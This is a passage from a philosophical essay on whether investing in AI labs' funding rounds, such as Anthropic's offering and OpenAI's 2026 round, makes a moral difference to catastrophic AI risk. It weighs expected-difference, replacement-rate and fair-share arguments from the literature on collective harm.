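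Hedden also grants that a producer might set up a business so that demand stays well away from the threshold. Customers could then know that they were far from it without knowing the figures. He sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers work independently and none controls the total. A funding round, however, has a single seller, who chooses the target. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *消息称Anthropic IPO获数倍超额认购 投资者需求强劲* (2026), reports that some companies open a public offering on cautious terms, hoping that strong demand will raise the final valuation and help the shares trade well on the first day. The seller's choice of terms can therefore be part of the reason an offering is heavily oversubscribed.

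Budolfson points out that if slack excuses the customer, factory farmers could make their meat unobjectionable to utilitarians by wasting more of it. A lab could give its investors the same excuse without wasting anything, by asking for less money than they offer.

A lead investor who sees the bids and helps set the target below them is like the voter with good polls, or a customer who knows that Richard overprints on purpose. Budolfson's description fits this investor better. But a lead investor usually commits before most of the other bids arrive, and other investors may be waiting for that commitment. The lead therefore knows less about the surplus when deciding whether to start than when later deciding whether to stay in or how much to take.

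A small investor may see only a number in the news. The Straits Times got its figure for Anthropic's orders from unnamed sources. 中财网 attributed the demand mainly to very large orders that some big investors had said they might place. If one of those investors changes its mind, the total can quickly fall by billions. The oversubscription multiple also doesn't show how much investors have padded their orders because they expect to receive less than they ask for.

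### A round that succeeds or fails as a whole

Suppose that in the invented round of a thousand tickets, the lab gets the whole $10 billion if bids reach that sum and nothing if they don't. Completing the round still means 80,000 expected deaths. An investor with a $10 million ticket expects the other bids to total about $30 billion, and models the uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5 billion.

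1. The ticket is pivotal only if the other bids come to at least $9.99 billion but less than $10 billion. Below that range the round fails even with the ticket, and above it the round succeeds without it.
2. The target is $20 billion below the centre of the curve, or four standard deviations. The height of the curve there is 1/(5√(2π)) × e^(−8), which is about 0.0000268 for each billion dollars.
3. The range is a hundredth of a billion dollars wide, so the chance that the other bids land in it is about 2.7 in 10 million.
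4. Multiplying that chance by 80,000 gives about 0.02 expected deaths.

This is about 3,700 times smaller than the original 80 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm is about $214,000, or 2% of the amount invested. An investor who planned to give the profits to a hospital could reasonably hope to do enough good to outweigh that harm.

But the investor may be wrong about the market. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bell curve is no guide at all, perhaps because the bids are mostly padding or because a crash is coming, and that the other bids could then total anything from nothing to $40 billion, with every amount equally likely. In such a market, the chance of landing in the decisive range is 0.01 ÷ 40, or 1 in 4,000, and the ticket carries 20 expected deaths. The two possibilities together give

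0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.

The investor is still 95% sure of the original description, but the expected harm has risen almost fifty-fold to about $10 million, as much as the investment. Nearly all of that harm comes from the market that the investor thinks is unlikely.

Other changes that look modest have similar effects:

| What the investor believes about the other bids | Chance of being pivotal, per 10 million | Expected deaths |
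|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around $30 billion, standard deviation $5 billion | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a 5% chance of any total from 0 to $40 billion | 128 | 1.0 |
| Bell curve around $30 billion, standard deviation $8 billion | 219 | 1.8 |
| Bell curve around $20 billion, standard deviation $5 billion | 1,080 | 8.6 |
| Any total from 0 to $40 billion, all equally likely | 2,500 | 20 |

The fourth row shows the result if the investor learned that a third of the expected bids were padding. The round would still have twice the money it needed.

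### How sure can an investor be?

Each percentage point of doubt about whether the bell curve applies adds about 0.2 expected deaths. The bell curve itself contributes 0.02, which is more than the doubt adds only if the investor gives the other market less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance. So measuring the bell curve more carefully is of little use to an investor who isn't already that sure it applies.

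Experience can hardly justify so much confidence. On the bell curve alone, a round like this would fall short about once in 32,000 attempts, and nobody has seen close to 32,000 funding rounds of this size. With the 5% doubt included, it would fall short about once in 80. An investor who had watched twenty such rounds fill couldn't tell from them which rate was right.

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had usually had little trouble raising more than it aimed for since the release of ChatGPT. But in its latest round, it set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and demand fell short. It cut the target to as much as $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.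 By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors longer to commit. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

That report came out about two weeks after Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He was right about Anthropic. But an investor who judged OpenAI's round by the demand for Anthropic's shares, or by OpenAI's own record, would have made the same mistake as a customer who relies on Richard's past sales in the month the shirts go out of fashion. Landymore reports that investors were worried about how fast OpenAI was spending and found its accounts hard to read, and that a downturn in AI shares had made matters worse. Because a downturn can scare off many bidders at once, very low totals are more likely than a bell curve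 based on calmer months would suggest.

OpenAI's round also differs from the invented one because it didn't succeed or fail as a whole. The company took $11 billion in a first close, meaning that it accepted the money it had and kept looking for the rest. An investor in such a round can make a difference without bringing the total to an exact figure. As long as the round is short of its target and the other bids stay fixed, every further $10 million is money the lab wouldn't otherwise have.

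The invented lab could do the same, keeping whatever it raises up to $10 billion. A ticket then carries the original 80 expected deaths if the other bids fall short of the target, and none if they reach it. With the 5% doubt included, the chance of a shortfall is about 1.25%, so a ticket carries 1 expected death overall. This is almost the same as in the round that succeeds or fails as a whole, because nearly all the risk comes from a market in which every total is equally likely. An investor with doubts of this kind can estimate the chance that the round will fall short and multiply it by 80, without finding the exact threshold. For a round in OpenAI's position in early December, with a little over half of its reduced target secured, that chance could easily have been one in two, which would give 40 expected deaths.

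Both versions assume that the lab never takes more than its target, but Anthropic raised nearly $20 billion more from its public offering than the most it had first planned to. That is about four cents for each dollar of the roughly $500 billion in orders. If the invented lab responded to demand in the same way, a $10 million bid would bring it about $400,000 on average and carry about three expected deaths, even if the round was certain to fill. This estimate averages over all the orders, and the banks running a sale might well ignore one small order, but it is about 150 times the bell curve's figure.

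Investors who can see the order book are best placed to rule out such possibilities. On the last evening of a sale, once the size and price are settled, a bank or lead investor with firm orders for three times the shares on offer could reasonably put the chance of a shortfall below 1 in 1,000. Someone who promised money to a special purpose vehicle two months earlier, after reading that the round was oversubscribed, could not justify an estimate that low.

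## What follows if another investor would have replaced the money

The estimate of 40 expected deaths for a ticket in a half-filled round assumed that the other bids were fixed. But a company that loses a backer will look for another, and a hesitant fund may take the place. If another investor always stepped in, refusing would be as futile in a struggling round as in a crowded one.

### Why a larger catastrophe doesn't help

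Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses "pre-emption" for cases in which, if one person doesn't act, someone else will do a similar thing with equivalent consequences. Even an investment as large as SoftBank's $30 billion in OpenAI can be a case of pre-emption, if another investor would have put in the same sum.

Venkatesh's first example is George, the chemist whom Williams imagined. The job is itself a threshold, because the weapons research depends on somebody taking it. But Williams stipulates that someone else will take the job if George refuses, so George doesn't make it any likelier that somebody will. His probability of making a difference is zero, so the expected difference is also zero, however large the harm. The same is true of you when Parfit's spare rescuer is ready to take your place on the platform.

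Tradable permits give a more realistic case. Suppose a government issues permits for 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and companies may buy and sell them. Someone gives up a flight to save a tonne. The airline then needs one permit fewer, a steelworks buys that permit and emits the tonne, and the year's total is still 100 million. Venkatesh adds that, even without permits, using less fuel wouldn't change total emissions if people were eventually going to burn all the world's fossil fuel, because another driver would burn the litre that one driver didn't buy.

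Some environmentalists avoid this problem by buying permits and never using them. An investor can't do the same, because buying new shares to keep them from a less careful owner still pays the lab.

Venkatesh doesn't think replacement is usually complete. Many emissions need no permit, some fuel may stay in the ground, and slower emissions may do less harm even if the total is the same. Someone who emits a tonne less probably reduces the world's emissions, but by less than a tonne. Broome put the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1, and on Venkatesh's view the true figure is lower but not zero. So consequentialists still have a reason to cut their emissions, though it may be too weak to outweigh the burden of doing so.

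### Putting a number on it

In the invented round of a thousand tickets, a $10 million ticket carries 80 expected deaths if nobody would replace the money and the investor can't tell how close the lab is to its next block of computing. If the replacement rate is *r*, the expected difference falls to

80 × (1 − *r*).

If other investors would replace 90% of the money, the investment adds 8 expected deaths. That number falls to 0.8 if they would replace 99%, and to zero if they would replace all of it.

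The defence doesn't always need complete replacement. The fund that would give its profit to a hospital and save ten lives breaks even when 80 × (1 − *r*) = 10, so investing is better on balance if the replacement rate, *r*, is above 0.875. An investor who expected to make $3 million and keep it would need a much higher rate. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm falls below $3 million only when *r* is above about 0.996. Probably nobody could estimate a replacement rate that precisely.

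An investor who is unsure of the replacement rate can average the possible rates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is 90% sure that others would replace all the money, and thinks they would otherwise replace half of it, should set *r* at 0.95, which gives 4 expected deaths. Nearly complete replacement is therefore a much weaker defence than it sounds when the potential harm is large.

An investor who knew that the lab had exactly enough money for ten blocks would need a different calculation. A shortfall of $100,000 would then leave the lab with enough for only nine, so replacing 99% of the investor's money would have the same effect as replacing none of it.

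### What complete replacement would require

For *r* to equal 1 in the sense the defence needs, other investors must give the lab the same sum, at the same time and on the same terms. Their money also mustn't be money that another lab would otherwise have received. OpenAI's round in the autumn of 2026 shows how each condition can fail.

OpenAI had still not filled its round by early December. In mid-November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a report, credited to CNBC, that the company had raised $15 billion, but Faisal gives $11 billion. By those figures, OpenAI was $5 billion to $9 billion short of the top of its reduced target. $9 billion would cover about two and a half months of adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate. If substitute investors turn up in the spring, their money can't pay for chips in December unless OpenAI borrows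 in the meantime.

The price also changed. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, $30 billion buys about 2.1% of OpenAI, while at $1.25 trillion the same stake raises about $26.8 billion. A lab that lowers its price to attract replacement investors must either accept less money or give up more of the company. Giving up more shares doesn't necessarily slow the work right away, but it leaves the lab with less equity to offer staff and later investors.

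Substitute investors may also want different things from the lab. Venkatesh considers a version of George's case in which another chemist might not take the job, so it seems that George should refuse. But a replacement could do more dangerous research than George would, and George may need the salary more. Venkatesh suggests that these possibilities might cancel out the chance that nobody takes the job.

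The harm an investor avoids by refusing and the harm added by substitute investors might cancel out, but only by luck. Suppose others would replace 90% of the investor's money, and each substitute dollar adds 10% more danger because its owner presses the lab to release models faster. Refusing removes 80 expected deaths, but the substitute money adds back 0.9 × 88 = 79.2. If others would replace 95%, the substitute money adds back 83.6, so refusing increases expected deaths by 3.6. An investor who wants to rely on this argument needs some evidence that the substitute would be more harmful, which is hard to find when neither of them would have any votes.

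Replacement money can also come from another lab's funding. Landymore reports that an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". This could mean that people put money into Anthropic that they would otherwise have put into OpenAI, or that Anthropic's price made OpenAI's look too high. In the second case, OpenAI lost investors, but their money didn't necessarily go to Anthropic.

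Suppose an investor declines $10 million of Anthropic's shares, and others buy them all, partly with $2.5 million they would otherwise have invested in OpenAI. Anthropic raises the same amount, but OpenAI raises $2.5 million less. If OpenAI can't replace that money, and a dollar does as much harm there as in the invented round, the refusal prevents 20 expected deaths. A worried investor who looks only at Anthropic's funding would miss this effect. If OpenAI could easily find the $2.5 million elsewhere, the effect would shrink towards zero.

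Withholding money may not reduce the danger even if no other investor replaces it. Venkatesh, following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, discusses clothing factory owners whose margins are so thin that anyone who treated workers better would lose orders to a harsher rival. Similarly, a lab that raised less might lose customers to another lab, which would buy the chips instead. The replacement rate measures only dollars, so an investor must also multiply 80 × (1 − *r*) by the fraction of the lost work that no rival would take over. If rivals would do half of it, the expected difference at a replacement rate of 0.9 is 4 deaths instead of 8.

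### Does one investment push others out or draw them in?

In a 2026 online discussion, one participant assumed that someone who supplies a billionth of a year's investment in AI adds a billionth of that year's danger. Another objected that a company that gets money from one person will choose to raise less from others. The second participant argued that the company's funding therefore rises slightly, by less than the amount invested, and that the company may also get a better interest rate and have less fundraising work. This participant thought the effect on the danger was real but very small, and used the argument to justify holding an index fund that includes AI companies.

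The point about fundraising doesn't support the writer's other claim, that the danger doesn't rise in proportion to the investment. If the replacement rate *r* is 0.9, a billionth of the money adds a tenth of a billionth of the danger, and twice as much money adds twice as much danger. Replacement reduces the danger each dollar adds, but the total still rises in proportion to the investment unless *r* varies with the sum invested.

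The first participant replied that investment works in nearly the opposite way. In this participant's example, one investor puts in a dollar, a second sees it and puts in a dollar too, and the company can then borrow another two dollars against what it has. Without the first dollar, the second investor doesn't invest either. The participant made an exception for people who buy existing shares on the open market, and said that selling such shares is mostly a signal.

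The story about Steve fits the formula if *r* is negative. When the investor withholds one dollar, the company loses four, so *r* is −3 and the expected difference of the invented ticket is 80 × (1 + 3) = 320 deaths. The disagreement is therefore about whether the true figure is below 80 or several times 80.

Both effects exist, and which one dominates depends on the investor's place in the round. A lead investor's commitment can draw in others who were waiting for it. A fund that bids late for an oversubscribed offering at a fixed price displaces other investors' money almost dollar for dollar. Even if that fund inspired Steve to bid, the bank would mostly divide the same shares among more people. Few investors will be certain which case applies to them. An investor who sees a 95% chance of complete replacement and a 5% chance that others will follow as Steve does has an average *r* of 0.95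 − 0.15 = 0.8. The ticket then carries 16 expected deaths.

### A downturn changes the rate

When OpenAI announced its $110 billion round in February 2026, an outside investor who turned down $10 million of shares could reasonably have thought that the decision would make almost no difference to the company. Eight months later, OpenAI had trouble filling a round less than a fifth as large.

OpenAI cut its target after a week of falling technology shares. Ma (2026) reports in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* that Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, its worst one-day fall ever, after it disclosed that it was spending even further beyond its income. OpenAI was also competing for money with companies raising very large sums. In the same week, SpaceX said it had closed $40 billion of debt financing, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of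 bonds.

The weak market didn't affect every lab equally. Anthropic had just disclosed fast-growing revenue and positive cash flow for the first half of the year, and within a month it had more orders than it could fill. An investor who declined both companies' shares in November was probably easy to replace at Anthropic and hard to replace at OpenAI. If the replacement rate was 0.99 at Anthropic and 0.3 at OpenAI, a $10 million investment would account for 0.8 expected deaths in the first case and 56 in the second. Those rates are guesses, but a single rate for "AI labs" could not have been right for both companies.

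The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, gives a reason to expect substitute investors to become unavailable at the same time. It describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when, for instance, chipmakers fund the labs that buy their chips. If a lab cuts its orders, a chipmaker that invested in it loses sales while its stake loses value, so it has less to invest in the next round. Other investors who own shares in that chipmaker lose money too. The investors a lab would normally ask to replace a missing backer may therefore be short of cash for the same reason that the backer left.

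Lenders can also replace an investor's money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings. The industry can therefore raise a lot of capital, but many companies are already seeking it. The Bank adds that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, a lab that borrows to replace a shareholder's money pays a higher interest rate, partly because its competitors are borrowing too.

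A lab with plenty of willing backers has little need to press an investor who has doubts. If it does press, the investor should suspect that other willing investors are scarce and that refusing would make a difference.

### One investor, or one of many alike

The calculation so far covers only what happens when one person changes their choice and everyone else reacts. But potential investors who worry about AI have read similar arguments and face similar offers, so if one of them finds the replaceability claim convincing, others probably will too. Perhaps each should ask what would happen if all of them refused to invest.

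Tallinn accepts his critics' point from this standpoint, which he called "the FDT perspective". Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as though deciding what everyone who reasons in the same way will do. Two calculators of the same model will show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If two people's decisions were linked that closely, neither could sensibly treat the other's choice as fixed while making their own. Tallinn said he uses the term loosely, to mean that he should think about policies for people like himself instead of single acts. He thought that he and Wei Dai plausibly belonged to one such group.

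Suppose forty worried investors each hold a $10 million ticket in the invented round, and unworried investors have $300 million ready to replace them. If one of the forty refuses, the substitutes cover the whole gap. If all forty refuse, they withhold $400 million and the lab is $100 million short. That shortfall is a tenth of a block and accounts for 800 expected deaths. The replacement rate is therefore 1 for any one investor alone, but 0.75 for the forty together. An equal share of those deaths is 20 per investor.

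The standpoint doesn't automatically favour refusing to invest. Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had acted similarly. He argued that his giving rises with his wealth and that safety work needs more money if AI advances faster. If forty people followed that policy, we would have to weigh all their grants against the 800 deaths. Tallinn admitted that the policy works poorly if dangerous AI comes very soon, because shares in a private startup are hard to sell.

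Dai, who has worked on theories of this kind, didn't accept Tallinn's use of them. He said he is very confused about how to apply them in practice and relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that people's decisions have very little of the link to one another that the theory needs. People differ in how they feel about risk, how they divide their money between spending and giving, their ethical views, and how far they trust an AI company's founders. He suspected that a typical person's choice is really linked to the choices of only a tiny group, made up of little more than copies of that person in other possible universes.

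Another participant thought functional decision theory could at most link the decisions of people who believe in it. If you refuse to invest because of the theory, someone who has never heard of it will decide as before. A third suggested that a looser version, with degrees of similarity, ought to support what people intuitively want from the theory, but didn't say how to measure similarity.

In the example, Dai's doubt is decisive. If only five of the forty are similar enough for their choices to be linked, they withhold $50 million, the substitutes supply it, and the effect is zero again. Reasoning as a member of a group helps only if the group is large enough to exhaust the substitutes. Dai refused mainly because he didn't want to signal approval, and that reason doesn't depend on any link between his decision and anybody else's.

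Chappell offers a test that doesn't require such a link. He asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffer, and how many would do so if morality required it. In the example, it takes thirty-one refusals to leave the lab short. If only twenty investors would be willing to refuse, the lab would still have its money even if they all did. A theory that excuses each of them is then also right to excuse the twenty as a group, and Chappell doesn't count this against consequentialism.

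He argues that if forty investors would be willing, none of them has good grounds to be so confident that the buffer will hold. Suppose an investor thinks that any number of the other thirty-nine, from none to all, is equally likely to refuse. Her own refusal leaves the lab short if at least thirty of the others also refuse, which happens in ten of the forty equally likely cases. The expected difference is then a quarter of 80 deaths, or 20, the same as dividing the 800 deaths equally among the forty.

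This answer depends on her not knowing what the others will do. If all forty have already committed their money and each knows it, any one of them can correctly calculate that withdrawing would save nobody. Chappell would normally place the fault with the others, but here each investor is also one of the others whom the rest would blame. If thirty-nine had refused instead, the fortieth would have had a reason to refuse as well, because doing so would have prevented 80 expected deaths. Expected difference therefore supports doing whatever the rest do, and by itself it doesn't move the forty from all investing to all refusing, which would be better.

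Investors could act together by agreeing to, which requires no special theory of decisions. Tallinn's critic in the 2025 discussion thought that people worried about AI should have coordinated to avoid helping another lab get started, but granted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost them any influence over the company. Whether such an agreement could have worked depends on how much other money was available in 2021. Tallinn's claim that venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start implies that the worried investors were too few to pass Chappell's test. The venture firms' early refusals, which Midha described, are evidence against that claim.

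## Can someone owe a share of a harm that refusing would not reduce?

Defenders of the fair-share reply think each of the forty worried investors has a reason to refuse even if the other thirty-nine have already committed their money and refusing alone would save nobody. If the defenders are wrong, the fair-share reply adds nothing in the cases where investors most often call their money replaceable.

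Two hypothetical funding rounds illustrate the disagreement. In the open round, a new lab needs at least $100 million to start. It has asked twelve investors for $10 million each, and nobody else is interested. If each of the other eleven is independently 80% likely to accept, the lab has a 62% chance of starting with a given investor's money and a 32% chance without it. In the full round, an established lab is selling $10 billion of shares at a fixed price, and 3,000 investors have placed firm orders of $10 million each. If one more investor places an order, they get some of the shares and the others each get slightly fewer.

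Expected difference counts heavily against joining the open round and not at all against joining the full one.

### A push that moves nothing

Nefsky explains the superfluity problem with a variation on Glover's car. A group has to get the car up a hill, and one member, called Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others work no less. Nefsky thinks it makes little sense to say that pushing is Small's fair share of the work, because his pushing does none of it. If he could do something useful instead, fairness might require him to do that.

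Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) retell a later example of hers in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*. Three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One of the three has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter does not buy a fourth. Without the $5 bill the hikers would get two bars, and without the $10 bill only one. The people with the bills therefore have strong reasons to put them in, and the person with the quarter has almost none.

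Nefsky uses Small against Cullity's idea that people should pull their weight in what the group ought to do, arguing that a contribution that makes no difference doesn't pull any weight. Someone might answer that it is still unfair to keep what others have given up. But in the water cart story, a person could avoid that unfairness by pouring the pint onto the ground, which would do nothing for the thirsty men. Similarly, an investor could be fair to the people who refused to join the full round by buying shares and burning the profit, so this kind of fairness doesn't require investors to keep money from the lab.

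In the open round, one investor's refusal cuts the lab's chance of starting almost in half, so refusing could be that investor's share of stopping it. The appeal to fairness fails in the full round because a refusal there doesn't reduce the lab's funding.

### Who belongs to the group?

Nefsky doubts Parfit's appeal to sets of harmful acts because of the same problem. If an act adds nothing to a harm, it is not obvious that the act belongs to the set that causes the harm.

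Kutz would answer that Parfit's torturers belong together because they intend to do their parts in a shared project. Nefsky imagines that each of them gets $50. A torturer who turns the dial only after working out that it won't affect the pain probably just intends to earn $50 without hurting anyone, and it is hard to describe that as doing his part in the torture. Kutz also allows that people can take part by expressing their membership of a group, as voters may do. But then someone could join the effort to help the thirsty men by wearing a T-shirt supporting it, which wouldn't explain why anyone should add water. Nefsky argues that Kantians have similar trouble, because a turn of the dial that does nothing to the victim doesn't seem to use the victim as a means.

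The torturer's excuse works less well for investors, because a shareholder makes money only if the lab does well, while the torturer gets $50 whether or not the victim suffers.

An investor's money also does more than Small's push. Nefsky says in a note that in the cases she has in mind, we could remove one person's act without replacing it and get the same outcome. This is true of Small's push and of the quarter, but not of a strong person who helps to push a car while others stand by, because someone else would otherwise have to do that person's work. An order in the full round is more like the strong person's push, because the lab spends the investor's money on chips and would otherwise have spent someone else's. The superfluity problem therefore supports "my sum is too small to matter" better than it supports "someone else would have paid".

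This supports Kutz's view more than Cullity's. Someone who invests in the full round has clearly taken part in funding the lab, but refusing would have done nothing to stop the funding.

### Is taking part enough?

Wieland and van Oeveren argued in 2020 that taking part matters even if it changes nothing. On their view, as Nye and colleagues describe it, an outcome often depends on an underlying quantity, such as the water in the cart or the money in the machine, and anyone who adds to that quantity participates in bringing about the outcome. In a funding round, the quantity is the money the lab receives. If the view covers harms as well as benefits, it counts against joining either round.

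Nefsky objects that the person with the quarter participates too, as does someone who adds one drop of water to the cart and drinks the rest of the pint. Wieland and van Oeveren could say that larger contributions give stronger reasons, but the vending machine case also counts against this. Suppose we give the third person more quarters, one at a time. Three quarters are as useless as one, but a fourth brings the total to $16 and buys another bar. The reason to put the money in jumps when the money starts to make a difference, rather than growing steadily with the amount.

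Wieland (2022), in *Participation and Degrees*, connects people's degree of participation to the attitudes they express. Wieland opens with the example of a party in 2020. A healthy guest will be fine, but if enough people go, the virus will spread and the health care system will collapse. On a view like this, a lead investor who praises the lab in public might participate more than a fund that quietly buys the same number of shares. Tallinn's degree of participation would be hard to judge, since he invested in Anthropic while warning that AI could kill everyone.

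### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky doesn't conclude that people can ignore collective harms. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory but doesn't think it will decide the election. Nefsky believes this voter is right about something important.

Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out the account that Nefsky built on this idea. An act that could be one of the causes of an outcome can help to bring it about if, at the time of the act, the outcome might happen but might also fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in that way. This condition excludes some useless acts. For example, a driver sees that a parking meter has time on it until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and adds more money anyway. The police see a time later than six and don't write a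 ticket. The extra money played a part in what they saw, but it didn't help, because the driver was never going to get a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

People can be much more likely to help bring about an outcome than to decide it. Nye and colleagues put the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million, for a voter in an arbitrary state. If the voter's candidate has an even chance of winning, that vote has a 50% chance of helping in Nefsky's sense. An investor in the open round has a 62% chance of helping the lab to start, about twice the 30% chance of being pivotal.

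The investor in the full round is like the driver at the meter. The lab can't run short of money, so another order can't help it. If the orders weren't quite firm, the investor would have some reason to refuse, but probably a weak one. Nefsky is inclined to think that such reasons are strongest when success and failure are about equally likely. Her account and the expected-difference reply therefore lead to much the same conclusions about both rounds.

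They disagree about other cases. Fanciullo replaces the other 9,999 people at the water cart with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Your pint is useless either way, but because the outcome is still open, adding it seems to count as help on Nefsky's account. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so if the men go thirsty, it won't be because too few people acted. This reply wouldn't work for a funding round. Suppose a lab needs $100 million, and one large fund will either supply all of it or walk away. A small investor's $10 million can't affect whether the lab starts. But the people who run the fund do act, and the round might fail because too few investors take part. Nefsky would therefore apparently have to count the $10 million as help.

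### Bringing an outcome closer

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, also think Nefsky's test implies that people have reasons they don't have. In their example, you and another game show contestant stand on opposite sides of a wall. You each win $1 million if you both raise a hand or if neither of you does. The other contestant raises hers. You have no reason to keep your hand down, but Nefsky's test implies that you do, because keeping it down would have helped if she had kept hers down too.

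Gunnemyr and Touborg suggest instead that you have a reason to do whatever makes a good outcome more secure, or brings it closer if it isn't going to happen. Suppose you and two others own boats on a lake, and the lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a cheap, toxic paint. All three of you use it. If you alone had chosen the safer paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one other owner, instead of two, would have had to choose differently to save it. They think this gave each owner a reason to use the safer paint.

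The full round works the same way. If the extra investor invests, 2,002 investors would have to withdraw before the lab fell short, compared with 2,001 if the extra investor declines. Declining brings a shortfall one withdrawal closer, so on this account the investor has a reason to decline even though the round will certainly fill.

Gunnemyr and Touborg defend their account with the principle that if everyone in a group does what they have reason to do, the group should get the best outcome available to it. Expected difference doesn't guarantee this, as the case of the forty worried investors shows. On their account, each of the forty has a reason to withdraw.

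According to a summary on the philosophy website PhilPeople, Hindriks objects that a principle of obligation based on this account is too flexible and gives the wrong answer when other people are firmly unwilling to change what they do. The full round looks like such a case, since 2,001 investors who want their shares aren't going to give them up. Gunnemyr and Touborg count every combination of the choices open to the people involved as a relevant possibility, however unlikely, but they don't try to say how strong the resulting reasons are. A reason to take one step towards an outcome that also needs 2,001 other people could be real but very weak.

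### How essential is the danger?

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson assumes that one purchase makes no difference and asks what could still be wrong with it. If simple complicity were enough, almost every purchase would be wrong, because oil companies commit serious abuses and almost everything we buy travels by vehicles that burn their fuel. Budolfson suggests asking how essential the harm is to the act, meaning how different the world would have to be for someone to do the same thing without that harm behind it.

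Budolfson compares a watch that a factory made in the ordinary way for the Nazi regime with soap that the regime made from the bodies of people it had killed. Buying either now would support nobody. He thinks we have strong reasons to refuse the soap but not the watch, because the regime could easily have had the watch made without abusing anyone. He also imagines two skin creams with the same total harm behind them. Producing one involves killing innocent people, though each death yields enough of an ingredient for 100,000 bottles. The harm behind the other comes from misconduct by suppliers and oil companies. He thinks a customer who needs one of them should choose the second, even if the choice affects nobody.

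On this view, the number of other orders doesn't matter, so an investor has the same reason to refuse in both rounds. It is harder to say how strong that reason is. Shares in a lab resemble the watch in that an AI catastrophe isn't essential to a profitable investment, and would probably destroy it.

The risk of a catastrophe is harder to separate from the investment. Budolfson's test depends on what is technically possible at the time, and he treats the essential parts of a company's business plan as closely tied to what it sells. If nobody knows how to control the systems that a lab plans to build, nobody can fund that plan without funding the risk. This could change if researchers learned how to control such systems. Budolfson makes a similar point about medical knowledge from Nazi experiments. He supposes that researchers in 1942 could gain this knowledge only by experimenting on people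 but could easily gain it in other ways today, and he concludes that we no longer have strong reasons to avoid using it.

His proposal is about harms and violations of rights. To apply it to labs, we would also have to accept that exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them even if no harm results.

### Must the reasons follow expected benefits?

Nye and colleagues argue that all such accounts need to make the strength of our reasons depend on expected difference. A good account should help us decide which group efforts to join, as well as show that we should join some. Suppose you can volunteer for a candidate for governor who has a commanding lead and plenty of helpers, or for a local candidate in a close race. The candidate for governor would do more good in office, but you should help the local candidate, who needs you more. An account that ignores how much your help is needed would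 imply that you should help the candidate for governor.

In another of their cases, two people will die of poisoning without an antidote. The first needs one dart of it and the second needs two. Other rescuers have just fired one dart at each of them, and you have one left. Your dart would be all that the first person needs but only half of what the second needs, so in that sense it would be a bigger cause of the first person's survival. But you should obviously fire it at the second person, because the first will survive without you.

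Nye and colleagues use a third case against Nefsky. In it, you want to help factory workers organise a union. The day shift needs three organisers, and three workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. The night shift needs four, and you have a 50% chance of persuading three workers there to join you. With your help, each campaign has a 50% chance of success, so Nye and colleagues think that Nefsky would have to rate them equally. But your help could determine the outcome only on the night shift. On the day shift, there would be enough organisers without you if the bill passed, and too few even with you if it didn't.

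Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of our reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefits, whether we explain those reasons by fairness, virtue, participation or helping. They count avoided harm as a benefit, so an investor's share of the duty to refuse would depend on a 30% chance of stopping the lab in the open round and would be zero in the full round. Fair shares would then be another way to explain expected difference, and perhaps a more persuasive one, since they suspect that many people care more about fairness or helping than about a tiny chance of deciding the result. They add that nobody can be certain in practice that an outcome is settled, so a real investor in a full round would usually have some reason to refuse, though a much weaker one.

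This is convincing when people have to choose where to help, because an hour spent on the governor's campaign can't be spent on the local one. Budolfson reaches the same verdict about two charities. One does more good per dollar on average, but your gift would make no difference to its enormous budget. The other does slightly less good on average, but would pass your money to poor people who would otherwise get nothing. He thinks you should give to the second.

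Refusing to invest doesn't use up a limited supply of help in the same way, since an investor can refuse both the open round and the full round on the same day. Refusing can still deprive people in need of money if the investor would have given them the profit.

### Joining a harm and failing to help

Small's push up the hill, the quarter and the unneeded dart are all useless attempts to help. Suppose instead that the others are pushing a car with someone trapped inside towards a cliff, and they pay Small $50 to push too. He is still too weak to make the car move any faster, but many people would still say he acted wrongly. The person in the car can ask him why he joined in, as the victim can ask Cullity's lookout, whereas nobody can complain that he failed to add a useless push on the hill.

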